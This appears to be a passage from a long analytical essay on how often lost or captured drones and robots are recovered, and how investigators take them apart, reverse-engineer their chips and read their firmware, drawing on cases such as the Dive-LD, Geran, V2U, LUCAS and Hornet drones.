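On 8 September 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards released pictures of an American Dive-LD, a 5.8-metre underwater vehicle, and said they had captured it that day at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. Palmer Luckey, the founder of its manufacturer, Anduril, confirmed the capture the next day, as Binnie reports in *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV*. Luckey said the vehicle had been working in the region for months and had operated for thousands of hours.

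The drone had then broken down and was "essentially dead in the water for more than a day", a US Central Command spokesman said, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’*. The Guards called the capture a complex intelligence operation. Reuters' *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* (2026) reports that Iran's embassy in Ghana joked that "our guys" had picked the drone up like a plastic bottle in a fishing net.

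On 6 September the Guards had announced an attack on an American unmanned submarine that was trying to enter the strait. Given the dates, that attack could have caused the breakdown, but Binnie notes that the Guards did not link the two events, and the Americans mentioned only a malfunction in their statements.

The US did not fetch or destroy the vehicle. TWZ's *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy’s Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured* infers that American forces had completely lost track of it, which is plausible because a broken underwater vehicle may be unable to report where it is. They may instead have known roughly where it was and decided that an older model was not worth a confrontation. The Pentagon said the vehicle had not collected sensitive data or carried classified sonar or radar, according to Military Times' *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*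 (2026).

Anduril had planned for losses of this kind. Luckey called the Dive-LD a mass-produced, "attritable" submarine, meaning one its owner can afford to lose, and said that capture was "an expected possibility". At about $2.5 million each, it is not cheap, but the company announced in 2024 that a new factory would raise its production capacity from 12 vehicles a year to 200. Kloeppel applied the same reasoning to his robotic flies, and it has the same drawback for an owner who wants secrecy. Although the vehicle did months of useful work, Iran still obtained it largely intact.

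### A Geran-3 in the sand and an American drone in the sea

The Geran-3, a jet-powered Russian attack drone with a wingspan of roughly three metres, is designed to explode on its target, so a successful one leaves only fragments. One launched against Ukraine ran out of fuel, came down in sand and did not detonate. By 2025 it had reached a Ukrainian defence ministry institution that dismantles Russian weapons, where it now hangs whole in a stairwell, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026).

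The drone carried a camera, a jet engine about the size of a large melon, and a mesh modem, a palm-sized radio that lets drones relay video and commands through one another. From the camera and modem, the researchers concluded that the drone could send back video and take orders in flight. Somebody had written a greeting on the body from "the engineers", apparently to a Ukrainian adviser on drones.

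The Geran-3 case shows the risk of relying on a machine to destroy itself. The drone carried enough explosive to do so, but it came down without detonating.

A fishing boat made an even less likely recovery in September 2026. CBS News' *Fishing boat reels in large U.S. military drone off Florida coast* reports that charter captain Daniel Arsenault saw what looked like an upside-down boat off the Florida coast. His passengers, who happened to be military helicopter pilots, identified it as a target drone, and he took it back to the dock and photographed it. The sheriff's department collected the drone, and the government later took it.

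The drone resembled a LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that costs about $35,000. Nearby Eglin Air Force Base said a LUCAS had hit the water during a test two days before the find, but would not confirm that it was the same drone. Photographs show it largely intact but missing its engine, propeller and nose cone, according to Military Times' *What a catch! Florida fishing boat reels in UAS resembling LUCAS drone* (2026). Nobody had shot it down, and someone out fishing found it by accident.

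### The chance of a first recovery

Cases like these show that machines are recovered, but not how often. A simple model shows how rare recoveries would have to be for a population of machines to stay unstudied.

Suppose an owner keeps *N* machines in operation and replaces each one that is lost. The loss rate λ is the fraction that fail or are brought down in a year, counting a working machine that somebody picks up as a loss. The recovery fraction *r* is the share of lost machines that reach someone able to recognise and study them. The owner then loses *N*λ machines a year on average, and investigators recover *N*λ*r* of them. Over *T* years the expected number of recoveries is

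m = NλrT.

To get the chance of no recovery at all, divide the *T* years into *n* short intervals. If recoveries are independent and equally likely at any time, each interval has a chance of about *m*/*n* of containing one. The chance that all *n* intervals pass without a recovery is (1 − *m*/*n*)^*n*, which approaches exp(−*m*) as the intervals get shorter. So

P(at least one recovery in T years) = 1 − exp(−NλrT).

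Suppose, for illustration, that an owner has 1,000 machines and loses 5% of them a year, and that investigators recover 1% of those lost. Nobody has measured these rates for a hidden population. At these rates, the owner loses 50 machines a year, and investigators recover one every two years on average. The chance of at least one recovery is 39% in the first year and 1 − exp(−5), about 99.3%, within ten years.

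Now suppose the owner wants the chance to stay below 10% for fifty years. Then *N*λ*rT* must be less than −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The owner will lose about 2,500 machines in that time, so *r* must be below

0.105 / 2,500 ≈ 0.004%,

or about one lost machine in 24,000.

| Recovery fraction | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
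| 0.1% | 39% | 63% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 0.004% | 2% | 4% | 10% |

A 5% annual loss rate is a favorable assumption for the owner, because it means a machine lasts 20 years on average. That would be remarkable for a small robot with a battery and moving parts. If machines last two years on average, the loss rate is 50%, and every recovery fraction in the table must be ten times smaller to give the same chances.

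The owner could also deploy fewer machines. The 95% standard for indefinite concealment allows a yearly risk of about 0.26%. If 5% of machines are lost each year and 1% of those are recovered, the owner could deploy at most five.

Stopping replacements helps much less, unless *r* is already tiny. An owner who deploys 1,000 machines once can lose only 1,000, so the chance that anyone ever recovers one is 1 − (1 − *r*)^1,000. That is more than 99.99% if *r* is 1%, but only about 4% if *r* is 0.004%.

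### Where the model could be wrong

In the illustrative case, investigators recover 0.5 machines a year, and the owner needs that rate to be about 200 times lower. A factor raised as an objection would only delay the first recovery unless it lowered the rate by close to that much.

Losses may not be independent, because a storm or a faulty software update can bring down many machines at once. Suppose the owner loses machines in batches of 50, with one batch a year on average. If each machine still has its own 1% chance of recovery, investigators recover at least one specimen from a batch 39.5% of the time, and their chance of recovering one within ten years falls only from 99.3% to 98.1%. But if all the machines in a batch fall into the same lake, for example, investigators may recover either all of them or none. With a 1% chance of recovering each whole batch, the ten-year chance is under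 10%. It reaches 18% after 20 years, so even this extreme case doesn't meet the 95% standard.

Not knowing *r* has a similar effect. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or zero. Putting the average, 0.5%, into the formula gives a 92% chance of recovery within ten years. The correct answer is about 50%, because nobody will ever recover anything if *r* is zero. The model therefore supports near-certainty about recovery only if there is good reason to think *r* isn't tiny.

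Owners may also retrieve or destroy their lost machines. In August 2022, an Iranian vessel tried to tow away a Saildrone, an unmanned surface craft, but the US Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter and stopped Iran from taking it, Reuters reports. The US also considered missions to destroy the lost RQ-170, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran*, but Iran kept the aircraft.

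If the owner retrieves 90% of lost machines, outsiders recover a tenth as many, but there is still a 63% chance that they recover at least one within 20 years. To make that unlikely, the owner would have to retrieve about 99.5%. This is very hard, because the fault that stops a machine may also stop it from reporting its position, and because a secret owner can't send a warship without attracting attention. For most populations of machines, retrieval only delays the first recovery by outsiders. The owner also has to retrieve machines quickly: the US government got its drone back from the Florida fishermen, but the photographs were already on Facebook.

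A more serious objection is that some machines work in remote places. A small machine that sinks in the deep ocean may be practically unrecoverable, and a population that works only there could have a recovery fraction far below 0.004%. But most owners want their machines near something worth watching, which is usually near people. Even the Dive-LD, which can dive to 6,000 metres, broke down where Iran could pick it up. Eglin's test range covers about 120,000 square miles of airspace over water, yet the fishermen found the drone within days. These examples are skewed towards recovery, because newspapers don't report drones that nobody finds. Remoteness therefore changes the conclusion for machines that work in the deep sea, but not much for machines that spy on offices.

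Finally, the person who finds a machine may not recognise it. A lost machine becomes a specimen only if it ends up somewhere people go, somebody notices it, that person realises it is unusual, and it then reaches an investigator. If each of these has a 32% chance, given the ones before it, *r* is about 1%. If each has an 8% chance, *r* is about 0.004%. Changing the chance of each step by only a factor of four makes the difference between near-certain recovery in ten years and probable concealment for fifty.

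For an insect-sized robot, 8% doesn't seem absurdly low, because a cleaner who sweeps up what looks like a dead beetle doesn't usually check whether it is a machine. If such robots become practical, this objection could change the conclusion for them. It is much less convincing for a hand-sized drone with visible rotors and circuit boards, which most people would recognise as a machine even if they didn't know whose it was.

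If someone recognises a machine but tells nobody, their silence usually only delays the machine's exposure, since it may still be in a drawer or a shed years later. A government's silence doesn't protect the owner at all, because its engineers can study the machine in private.

These effects multiply. If an owner retrieves 90% of lost machines and the rest are 20 times less likely to reach an investigator, the owner gets the full 200-fold reduction. But the gains may not be independent, because places where strangers rarely go are often hard for the owner to reach too. *r* will also change once one specimen becomes public, because people will know what to look for, and some may remember picking up a similar machine years earlier.

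## Taking the hardware apart and copying it

Once an investigator has one of the robots, the owner has to hope that nobody can work out its design. Copying the robot takes materials and a factory as well as the design.

### A teardown from start to finish

In October 2026, The Kyiv Independent described how the Ukrainian defence ministry institution with the Geran-3 in its stairwell dismantles and studies Russian weapons. The researchers identify each drone and document its basic features. They then take it apart to map its internal systems, trace the components to their manufacturers and work out what each part contributes to the flight.

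Documentation comes first because dismantling destroys evidence. Photographs record where each cable ran and what held each part in place. Before dismantling begins, an X-ray can also show batteries, hidden wiring and anything that might explode. The researchers use workmanship to judge whether a part is an improvised addition or something the drone's designers planned for. A planned part may mean that an experiment is entering regular production. In a Russian drone from late 2022, they found a Canon camera still in its shop casing, with glue holding its settings in place against vibration. A few months later they recovered a Sony camera stripped down to its lens and wiring. Some drones have "E" or "EE" on their tail fins, which the researchers believe stands for "experiment".

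Mapping the circuits means finding out which component connects to which. On a simple board, an investigator can follow the copper tracks by eye and check them with a meter. Complex boards have several layers of wiring, most of it out of sight. The Iranian flight controller in early Geran drones had eight layers of circuit boards, according to *From Shahed to Geran*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. In *Printed Circuit Board Deconstruction Techniques* (2014), the engineer Joe Grand tried several ways of seeing the hidden layers, including X-raying the board and sanding it down to photograph each layer. Sanding ruins the board, so an investigator with only one specimen would leave sanding until last.

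Tracing the components is often the most productive step, because most carry a printed part number and the manufacturer's data sheet explains what every pin does. Investigators may not even need the drone to do this. In *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, Faragasso, of the Institute for Science and International Security, identified components of a Russian attack drone from online photographs. Tape covered the motor's logo in some of the photographs, but the motor was still recognisable, apparently as a Czech model popular with model-aircraft hobbyists.

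Scratching off the markings works a little better than tape. The Ukrainian researchers have antenna chips with the markings scratched away, which they think was an attempt to hide how American and European electronics reach Russia despite sanctions. One of them said that identification is still possible, but may require an investigation with specialised equipment instead of a glance at a label. An investigator can compare the chip's size and pin layout with catalogues, measure its signals, or open the package and look for a name or part number, which many manufacturers print on the silicon itself.

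In early autumn 2026, a new variant of the Geran-5 came down almost intact in a Ukrainian field. Russia had tried to conceal the markings on some of the drone's signal processors and motion sensors, but Ukrainian military intelligence identified 93 foreign components, 52 of them American, according to UA.News' *Most of the foreign components of the new Russian Gerani-5 were manufactured*. The investigators also recognised a small computer they had seen doing a different job in another drone. Erasing markings slows investigators down, but less so as their collection of known parts grows.

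Working out what a part is for can be much harder than naming it. The researchers recently found a magnetometer, which measures the Earth's magnetic field, in a Geran. They suspect it could keep drones on course under jamming, but would not confirm this before finishing their tests. At about the same time, *Ukraine finds US-made navigation sensor inside Russia's new jet-powered drone* (Katola, 2026) reported that Ukrainian intelligence had identified an American sensor that reduces gyroscope drift in a Geran-4. Nobody has said publicly whether the two are the same device.

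The institution can take months or years to reconstruct Russian technology. It lacks equipment and expertise, and some electronic components are nearly impossible to decipher without proprietary information that manufacturers often refuse to share.

Trench Art's *A Proficient Chinese Spy Helped a Ukrainian Tech Team Jam Russian Drones* relays the account of Night Watch, a Ukrainian group that builds jammers. The group had learned from debris that a new series of Shahed drones received satellite signals on three frequency bands, where older ones used one. It wanted an intact receiver so that it could look for weaknesses, but the Chinese manufacturer would not sell it one. Night Watch says it recruited someone inside the company, who delivered the hardware, documents and software within weeks. If the story is true, a robot owner who buys parts from suppliers has to worry about the suppliers'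 employees as well as lost machines.

### The contents of a V2U

The V2U, a Russian attack drone with a wingspan of 1.2 metres, is one of the closest real machines to the hypothetical robots. Ukrainian military intelligence says it can search for and select targets by itself. Russian forces have apparently used it since February 2025, and the Ukrainians had published a list of its components by 9 June, about four months later, when Hubina (2025) reported on it in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*.

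Most of the details below come from Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, Vincent's *AI-enabled Russian loitering munition built on NVIDIA, Sony & Intel components* (2025), and C-UAS Hub's *Ukraine reveals AI-guided Russian drone built with foreign components*. The Defence Intelligence of Ukraine (2025) named the brand of the servos in a report on a different drone.

| Part | Maker and model | Origin |
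|---|---|---|
| Main computer | Leetop A203 with an NVIDIA Jetson Orin module | China and United States |
| Image sensor | Sony IMX477, 12.3 megapixels | Japan |
| Motor | Shanghai Dualsky Models, brushless | China |
| Motor speed controller | T-MOTOR | China |
| Servos | KST | China |
| Mobile-network modem | Microdrive Tandem-4GS-OEM-11 | Russian label, reportedly Chinese parts |
| Wi-Fi and Bluetooth adapter | Intel AC-8265 | United States |
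| Microcontroller | STMicroelectronics | Switzerland |
| Relay | TE Connectivity | Ireland |
| GPS module, rangefinder, solid-state drive, power supplies | Various | China |

The Ukrainian analysts inferred some of the drone's behaviour from its parts. It has only one GPS module, so they think its designers expected jamming and did not want to depend on satellites. It has a good camera and a powerful computer, so they think it navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. This is a sensible inference, but other software could use the same camera and computer quite differently.

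Examining the hardware has not settled whether a person can steer a V2U. C-UAS Hub reports that an operator can fly it by video over the mobile network, using its modem and a Ukrainian SIM card. Bondar (2026) writes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Ukrainian analysts found none of the communication components an operator would need in intercepted V2Us. The two accounts may be based on different versions of the drone.

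The list covers most of what someone would need to buy to build a similar drone. It leaves out the airframe, which a workshop can measure, and the software that picks the targets.

### Reading a custom chip

The V2U's designers bought chips with public data sheets, which help investigators. An owner can deny them that help by commissioning a custom chip. If designing the chip and preparing to manufacture it cost $10 million, this would add $100 to the cost of each of Kloeppel's 100,000 robotic flies, but $100,000 to the cost of each machine in a population of 100. Custom chips therefore make the most sense for large populations, which also lose the most machines to capture.

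A chip has transistors at the bottom and several layers of metal wiring above them. The transistors form gates, small circuits that each carry out a simple logical operation such as AND. In *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering* (2009), Torrance and James describe how specialists recover the circuit:

1. A technician removes the package, usually with acid, to expose the silicon.
2. The technician strips the chip one layer at a time, with chemicals, plasma or polishing, and photographs each layer through a microscope.
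3. Software joins the photographs into one large picture per layer and lines up the layers.
4. Analysts identify the gates and follow the wires between them. The result is a netlist, a complete list of gates and connections.
5. They work out what the netlist does by looking for groups of gates that add, count or store numbers.

Reverse engineering a chip can be cheap if the chip is small. In *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (2008), Nohl, Evans and colleagues polished down the chip from a common contactless card and photographed it through an ordinary optical microscope. The circuit used about 70 types of gate, so the team only had to work out each type once and could use software to find the repeats. They recovered an encryption method that the manufacturer had kept secret for years.

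At the other extreme, the Orin chip has about 17 billion transistors. Stripping and photographing it would be an enormous job, but understanding a V2U doesn't require it, because the chip is on sale with documentation. A robot's custom chip would probably fall in between. Investigators would prefer to have several copies, since the process destroys the chip and a polishing mistake can ruin a layer.

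### Disguised gates and locked circuits

A chip designer can try to make the netlist misleading. One method, circuit camouflage, uses gates that look identical under a microscope but perform different logical operations. For example, a gate can contain dummy connections so that an analyst can't tell whether it is a NAND, a NOR or an XOR. If 20 gates each have these three possibilities, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, candidate circuits. With 100 such gates there are about 5 × 10^47, too many to test one by one.

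But an investigator can rule out many candidates with a single test. El Massad, Garg and Tripunitara, in *Integrated Circuit (IC) Decamouflaging* (2015), used a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. It looks for an input on which at least two of the remaining candidates would give different outputs. The investigator applies that input to a working chip, eliminates every candidate whose output differs from the chip's, and repeats. When no such input remains, all the surviving candidates behave identically, so any of them correctly describes what the circuit does. If each test eliminated half the candidates, 32 tests would be enough for the 3.5 billion. The team solved benchmark circuits in minutes, although earlier work had suggested that camouflage could hold up an attacker for thousands of years.

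A designer can change what a gate does by altering the impurities in the silicon, without changing the visible wiring. Sugawara and colleagues showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that an electron microscope can reveal such alterations.

Logic locking adds gates that take a secret key as an extra input. With the wrong key, the circuit gives wrong outputs. It is usually meant to stop a dishonest factory, which has the full design but not the key, from selling extra chips. In *Evaluating the Security of Logic Encryption Algorithms* (2015), Subramanyan, Ray and Malik applied the same kind of solver to circuits locked by six published methods and recovered a working key for 418 of 441 circuits (95%).

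Designers responded with locks that let each test eliminate only one wrong key. A 64-bit key has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values, so trying them at a billion a second would take up to 585 years. But this also means that each wrong key gives wrong outputs on hardly any inputs. A copier could pick a key at random and get a circuit that nearly always works, which may be enough for a functional copy. Later designs are meant to avoid this weakness, but researchers have continued to publish attacks on them.

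Locking has a more basic problem in a captured machine, which has to contain the key to work. In *The Key is Left under the Mat* (2020), Rahman, Tajik and colleagues showed that someone with an unlocked chip can read the key by optical probing, which uses light to detect the state of the transistors.

The solver attacks require a working chip. The investigator must be able to set its inputs and read its outputs, ideally including the values it stores between steps. A crash may have destroyed the only chip, and an owner can disable the test connections that expose its internal values. Disguise and locking can therefore add months to an investigation of a complex chip, but published research gives an owner little reason to rely on them for 20 years.

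### Exact copies, functional copies and imitations

An *exact copy* matches the original part for part, closely enough that a mechanic could swap parts between the two. A *functional copy* does what the original does, whether or not it has the same parts and code. An *inspired design* borrows a shape or an idea but may perform quite differently, and its designers may never have handled the original.

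The Soviet Tu-4 bomber, the standard example of an exact copy, differed slightly from the American B-29 it was based on. Three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944, and the Soviet Union kept them. In 1945 Stalin ordered Andrei Tupolev's design bureau to copy the aircraft. Gordon and Rigmant recount in *Tupolev Tu-4* (2002) that the engineers took one B-29 apart, flew another and kept the third as a reference. American aluminium sheet came in fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills worked in millimetres, so the engineers had to choose the closest thickness for each part and recheck the part's strength. They also fitted Soviet engines and guns. The Tu-4 first flew in May 1947 and entered service in 1949.

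The Soviet K-13 missile came closer to its original. In September 1958, Taiwanese fighters fired American Sidewinder missiles at Chinese MiG-17s, and according to the usual account one lodged in a MiG without exploding. China passed it to the Soviet Union, which adopted the K-13 in 1960. Some accounts say a Swedish spy also supplied documents about the Sidewinder, so the Soviets may not have relied on the captured missile alone.

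Iran called its flying-wing drones copies too, but most of them look more like designs inspired by the American RQ-170. Iran had the RQ-170 from December 2011 and claimed to have flown a copy in November 2014. The Saegheh, unveiled in 2016, has a similar outline but is considerably smaller, and there is no good public evidence that it reproduces the original's sensors or stealth. In February 2018, Israel shot down a drone of this family that had entered its airspace from Syria and recovered the wreckage, so its engineers could study the Iranian design.

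The US military admits that LUCAS is a functional copy of the Iranian Shahed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that American forces had captured a Shahed, "pulled the guts out" and sent it back to America, according to Free Beacon's *The US Military's Newest Low-Cost Weapon*. Bloomberg Government's *US Deploys Cheap Attack Drone Copied From Iranian Technology* (2025) identifies the Arizona company SpektreWorks as the designer. SpektreWorks advertised its version, the FLM 136, as a realistic imitation of an enemy weapon. A specification sheet cited by the military news site Sandboxx lists its payload as up to 40 pounds. The Iranian warhead in the first Gerans weighed 118 pounds, so if LUCAS is similar to the FLM 136, it carries about a third as much.

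Free Beacon, citing The New York Times, dates the start of the reverse engineering to 2024. The US announced on 28 February 2026, 14 to 26 months later, that it was using the drones in combat. The capture must have happened before the reverse engineering began, but nobody has published its date. Sandboxx quotes two commentators who say the US built its version "in under a year", which is hard to reconcile with a start in 2024 unless they are counting only part of the work.

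By 2 March, two days after the announcement, a post on X reported that people in Iraq had recovered an almost intact LUCAS. A single post is weak evidence, but Sandboxx also reports that images of a recovered LUCAS started a discussion about its satellite terminal, and that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX builds such terminals, replied to say which network it used. This makes it more likely that the find was real.

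The Czech company SPARK developed its "Jan Žižka" drone from a captured Russian one called "Prince Vandal of Novgorod". Both trail a long optical fibre that carries video and commands, so radio jamming does not affect them. In UNITED24 Media's *How Reverse-Engineered Russian Drones Ended Up Flying for Ukraine*, the head of the group that funded production says she had often seen the remains of such drones, but they were unusable, and she calls the intact one a "gift from heaven". SPARK makes the body, batteries and fibre spools mostly in the Czech Republic, and volunteers assemble the drones. The functional copy reportedly costs about a third as much as comparable systems.

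| Original and copy | Specimen in hand | Copy in use | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-29 and Tu-4 | July 1944 | 1949 | About 5 years |
| Sidewinder and K-13 | September 1958 | 1960 | About 2 years |
| RQ-170 and Iranian flying wings | December 2011 | February 2018 at the latest | About 6 years |
| Shahed-136 and LUCAS | Not public | February 2026 | 14 to 26 months from the start of work |
| Prince Vandal and Jan Žižka | Not public | January 2026 at the latest | Unknown |

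According to the UNITED24 article, Russia had been using these fibre-optic drones for roughly a year. If so, the Czech project can't have taken much longer than that.

Five famous cases are a biased sample, since failed attempts at copying rarely become well known. But they show that two years can be enough to copy even a guided missile. An owner who needs 20 years of protection can't rely only on the hardware being hard to copy.

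### Knowledge that no specimen contains

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that imitating an advanced weapon has become much harder. Modern weapons contain so many interacting components that a small flaw in one can cause trouble in several others. Engineers learn to prevent this by designing, testing and failing, and much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which they can't fully write down. A laboratory can measure the shape and chemical composition of a captured turbine blade, but the captor would still lack the designs that cracked in testing, the habits of the technicians who cast the blade and the furnace they used.

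Before the First World War, Germany quickly built battleships to match Britain's Dreadnought. A century later, China struggled to match the American F-22 fighter despite extensive espionage, and had particular trouble with jet engines. China has since fitted its J-20 fighter with domestic engines, so these difficulties may have delayed it for a long time rather than stopped it permanently.

The Soviet Union already had a large aircraft industry when it copied the American B-29 bomber as the Tu-4. Its engine designers had worked for years on engines descended from a licensed American design, so they knew how to build their own engine and didn't need an exact copy of the B-29's.

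To make its Geran drones, which are often described as copies of the Shahed, Russia bought knowledge from Iran that a specimen would have lacked. CSIS reports that Russia agreed to pay Iran $1.75 billion for the right to make the drones, and that the factory at Alabuga began by assembling components from Iran.

The need for tacit knowledge does little to protect cheap drones from copying, however, because they contain so many commercial parts. Making an image sensor takes enormous tacit knowledge, but a copier can simply buy one from Sony. In July 2025, the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine described a Russian reconnaissance and decoy drone made entirely from Chinese components, with nearly half of its onboard systems from a single company. Russia did not need an advanced electronics industry of its own to build it. Some of the parts were themselves copies, including a radio module that a Chinese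 manufacturer had cloned from an Australian one. The Shahed's engine is an Iranian clone of a German design, and another Russian factory later replaced it with one of two Chinese clones of the same design, according to CSIS.

This reply seems right for the V2U, LUCAS and the Czech drone. It is weaker where performance depends on a part that is hard to make and that suppliers can refuse to sell. It hardly applies to insect-sized robots, since no shop sells a complete set of artificial muscles and wings for a one-gram flyer. A rival who found Hsiao's robot could measure everything in it and still spend years learning to make muscles that don't fail.

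But tacit knowledge protects a hidden population less than it protects a fighter jet, because an investigator can understand what a machine does, recognise another one or design a countermeasure without building one. The rival with Hsiao's robot would know from the first afternoon that such a flyer exists, roughly what it weighs and what sensors it carries. The owner also faces a trade-off in choosing parts. Commercial parts are easy to identify and copy but have thousands of possible buyers, whereas custom parts are harder to understand but point to the few organisations that could have made them.

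### The captured Hornet

Ukraine has used the Hornet, an American attack drone with a wingspan of 2.2 metres, since the spring of 2025. Its manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, developed the guidance and targeting software in-house. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of them in three months. With so many in use, Russia has had plenty of debris to study.

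By May 2026, Russian analysts had learned a great deal about the hardware, including the model of the motor, the make of the battery cells, and details of the two daytime cameras and the satellite receiver (Shumlianskyi, 2026, *American Hornet*). Shumlianskyi reports no findings from the code, but Russian analysts may still have read it, because he relied on Russian analyses of debris and on media reports, and deliberately left out anything that might help Russia.

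Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports, citing the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, that Russia has captured and dismantled a Hornet and reverse-engineered the hardware. It adds that the operational advantage "doesn't transfer with the airframe" because it lies in proprietary software. According to the headline, Russia captured the drone without that software. This can't be literally true of an intact drone unless its storage had been erased, because a drone that recognises targets by itself has to carry the software to do so. The claim makes more sense if it means that Russia could not read or use the software.

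Even so, the evidence for it is weak. The article reports that Hornets were still damaging Russian supply lines, and that Russian military channels admitted it. But Russia could have read all the code and still lost trucks to Hornets, because knowing how a drone chooses a target does not stop it. A government that had extracted the software would also have good reason to keep quiet.

A Russian counterclaim appears in Newsbash's *Когда посмотрели* (2026), where the air-defence commentator Yuri Knutov says that jamming forced an undamaged Hornet to land and that specialists found target-selection algorithms in its software. He adds that when the battery runs low, the drone searches for something to hit as it destroys itself, and may select a civilian vehicle. This counterclaim is no better supported than the original claim, since Newsbash gives no code, document or second witness, and the accusation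 is useful to Russia during a war.

Dmitry Kuzyakin, the director who had earlier described a captured Ukrainian jet drone, has given the most detailed Russian account of how the Hornet behaves. In Gazeta.Ru's *В России рассказали об использовании ВСУ американских дронов, устойчивых к средствам РЭБ* (2026), he says it navigates by tracking the movement of the ground below its camera and can choose and attack targets without an operator. According to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), he said in October that it flies a set distance from its starting point, turns along a road and searches for types of object listed in a database. He may well be right, but he doesn't say how he knows, and somebody who had watched many attacks and examined the cameras could have guessed most of it. But Shumlianskyi writes that the operator sees the suggested targets and decides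 which one to attack. Russian analysts could have settled that disagreement if they had read the software, though the drones may have more than one mode.

It is also unclear how much Russia would gain from copying the airframe. Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired Russian colonel, says in Gazeta.Ru's *Что такое дроны Hornet и как они могут повлиять на ход СВО* that Russia's V2U partly corresponds to the Hornet. The V2U was already in use by February 2025, so it can't be a copy of a Hornet that Russia captured later. Russia already had a propeller drone with a camera and a capable computer, so any large difference in performance between the two probably comes from the software, build quality or number of drones.

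Russia has at least tried to counter the Hornet. Lenta.ru's *В зоне СВО появился «Антихорнет»* (2026) reports that the manufacturer of a new jammer, the "Antihornet", told the news agency TASS in December 2026 that the jammer had reached the war zone. No independent test of it seems to be public. Building a jammer doesn't require knowing how the drone recognises a truck.

There is good evidence that Russia understands much of the Hornet's hardware, but no Russian copy of the whole system has appeared in public. The claim that Russia could not read the software is only a plausible guess, which one Ukrainian outlet repeated from another.

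## Reading the software out of a captured machine

Ukrainian investigators say they had little trouble reading the software of a Russian drone that picked its own targets. The drone, a small fixed-wing attack model called the Molniya, flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026, hit a wall and exploded, killing three people. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported for The New York Times that it carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, the same family of small computer as the V2U. Ukrainian officials told him that the module was not encrypted. They could look through the terrain images that kept the drone on course, and see from the code which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks.

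Those officials are the only source for the claims about the software. Nvidia confirmed that modules in the newspaper's photographs were Jetson Orins, but the photographs show two other drones, which had not exploded. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that modules from several drones, including intact test drones, carried no encryption, but Kramer makes that claim only about the July attack.

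Still, the claim is plausible. According to Meduza, the drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator, and the one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six that transmitted nothing. The software for choosing a target therefore had to be on board. Disk encryption on a Jetson is also optional, and the designers of a cheap drone meant to explode may not have bothered with it.

Ukrainian commanders had already guessed from the missing antennas and the Nvidia modules that the drones were autonomous. From the software, they also learned what the drones were looking for, which they could not have learned from a circuit board. Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have since propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The list of targets would have given them good reason to do this, though the defenders could also have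 worked out the targets from what the drones hit.

### Getting a copy of the firmware

A robot's simplest controllers often keep their software in memory inside the chip. Larger programs, along with neural network weights, maps and recordings, usually go on a separate memory chip or a solid-state drive. These keep their contents without power, so a drone with a dead battery and a broken frame may still have readable software.

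The easiest way to get the software is to download an update file from the manufacturer. The owner of hidden robots would not publish one, but somebody might record an update sent by radio. An investigator can also attach a computer to the debugging connections, small metal pads that engineers use to test a circuit board. Through some of them, the computer can pause the processor and read its memory, unless the manufacturer has locked them. Others only send out messages as the machine starts up. The investigator can also read the memory chip directly, by clipping wires to its legs or removing it from the board.

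More, Sudhakaran and Carvalho (2026), in *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones*, tried several of these methods on three inexpensive Holy Stone quadcopters aimed at beginners. They mainly clipped a USB reader to each drone's memory chip and copied everything on it. On two of the drones, the HS175D and the HS720, between half and three quarters of the attempts worked, depending on the type of clip. Most failures came from poor contact.

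Copying a chip is easier than knowing whether the copy is any good. On the third model, the HS360S, the reading software reported success but produced files that were mostly blank and differed from one attempt to the next. More and colleagues therefore checked that each copy was the right size, that repeated copies were identical and that the contents looked like firmware. The last check used entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the data are. If a fraction *pᵢ* of the bytes in a stretch of data have the value *i*, the entropy is

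H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

bits per byte. A stretch in which every byte is the same scores 0, and one in which all 256 possible values are equally common scores 8. Blank memory scores near zero, program code somewhere in the middle, and compressed or encrypted data close to 8.

| Model | Copy size | Average entropy | What the copy contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| HS175D | 16 MiB | 6.58 | Start-up program, Linux system and compressed files |
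| HS720 | 8 MiB | 1.58 | Small Linux system and settings, with large blank areas |
| HS360S | 8 MiB | 0.19 | Almost entirely blank |

High entropy alone can't show whether data are compressed or encrypted, because both look random, so More and colleagues also searched for the standard markers at the start of common file types. They found these in the copy from the HS175D, so most of its apparent randomness came from compression, which anyone can undo. Their paper is inconsistent about whether they got a usable copy from the HS360S, but the copy they measured was not working firmware.

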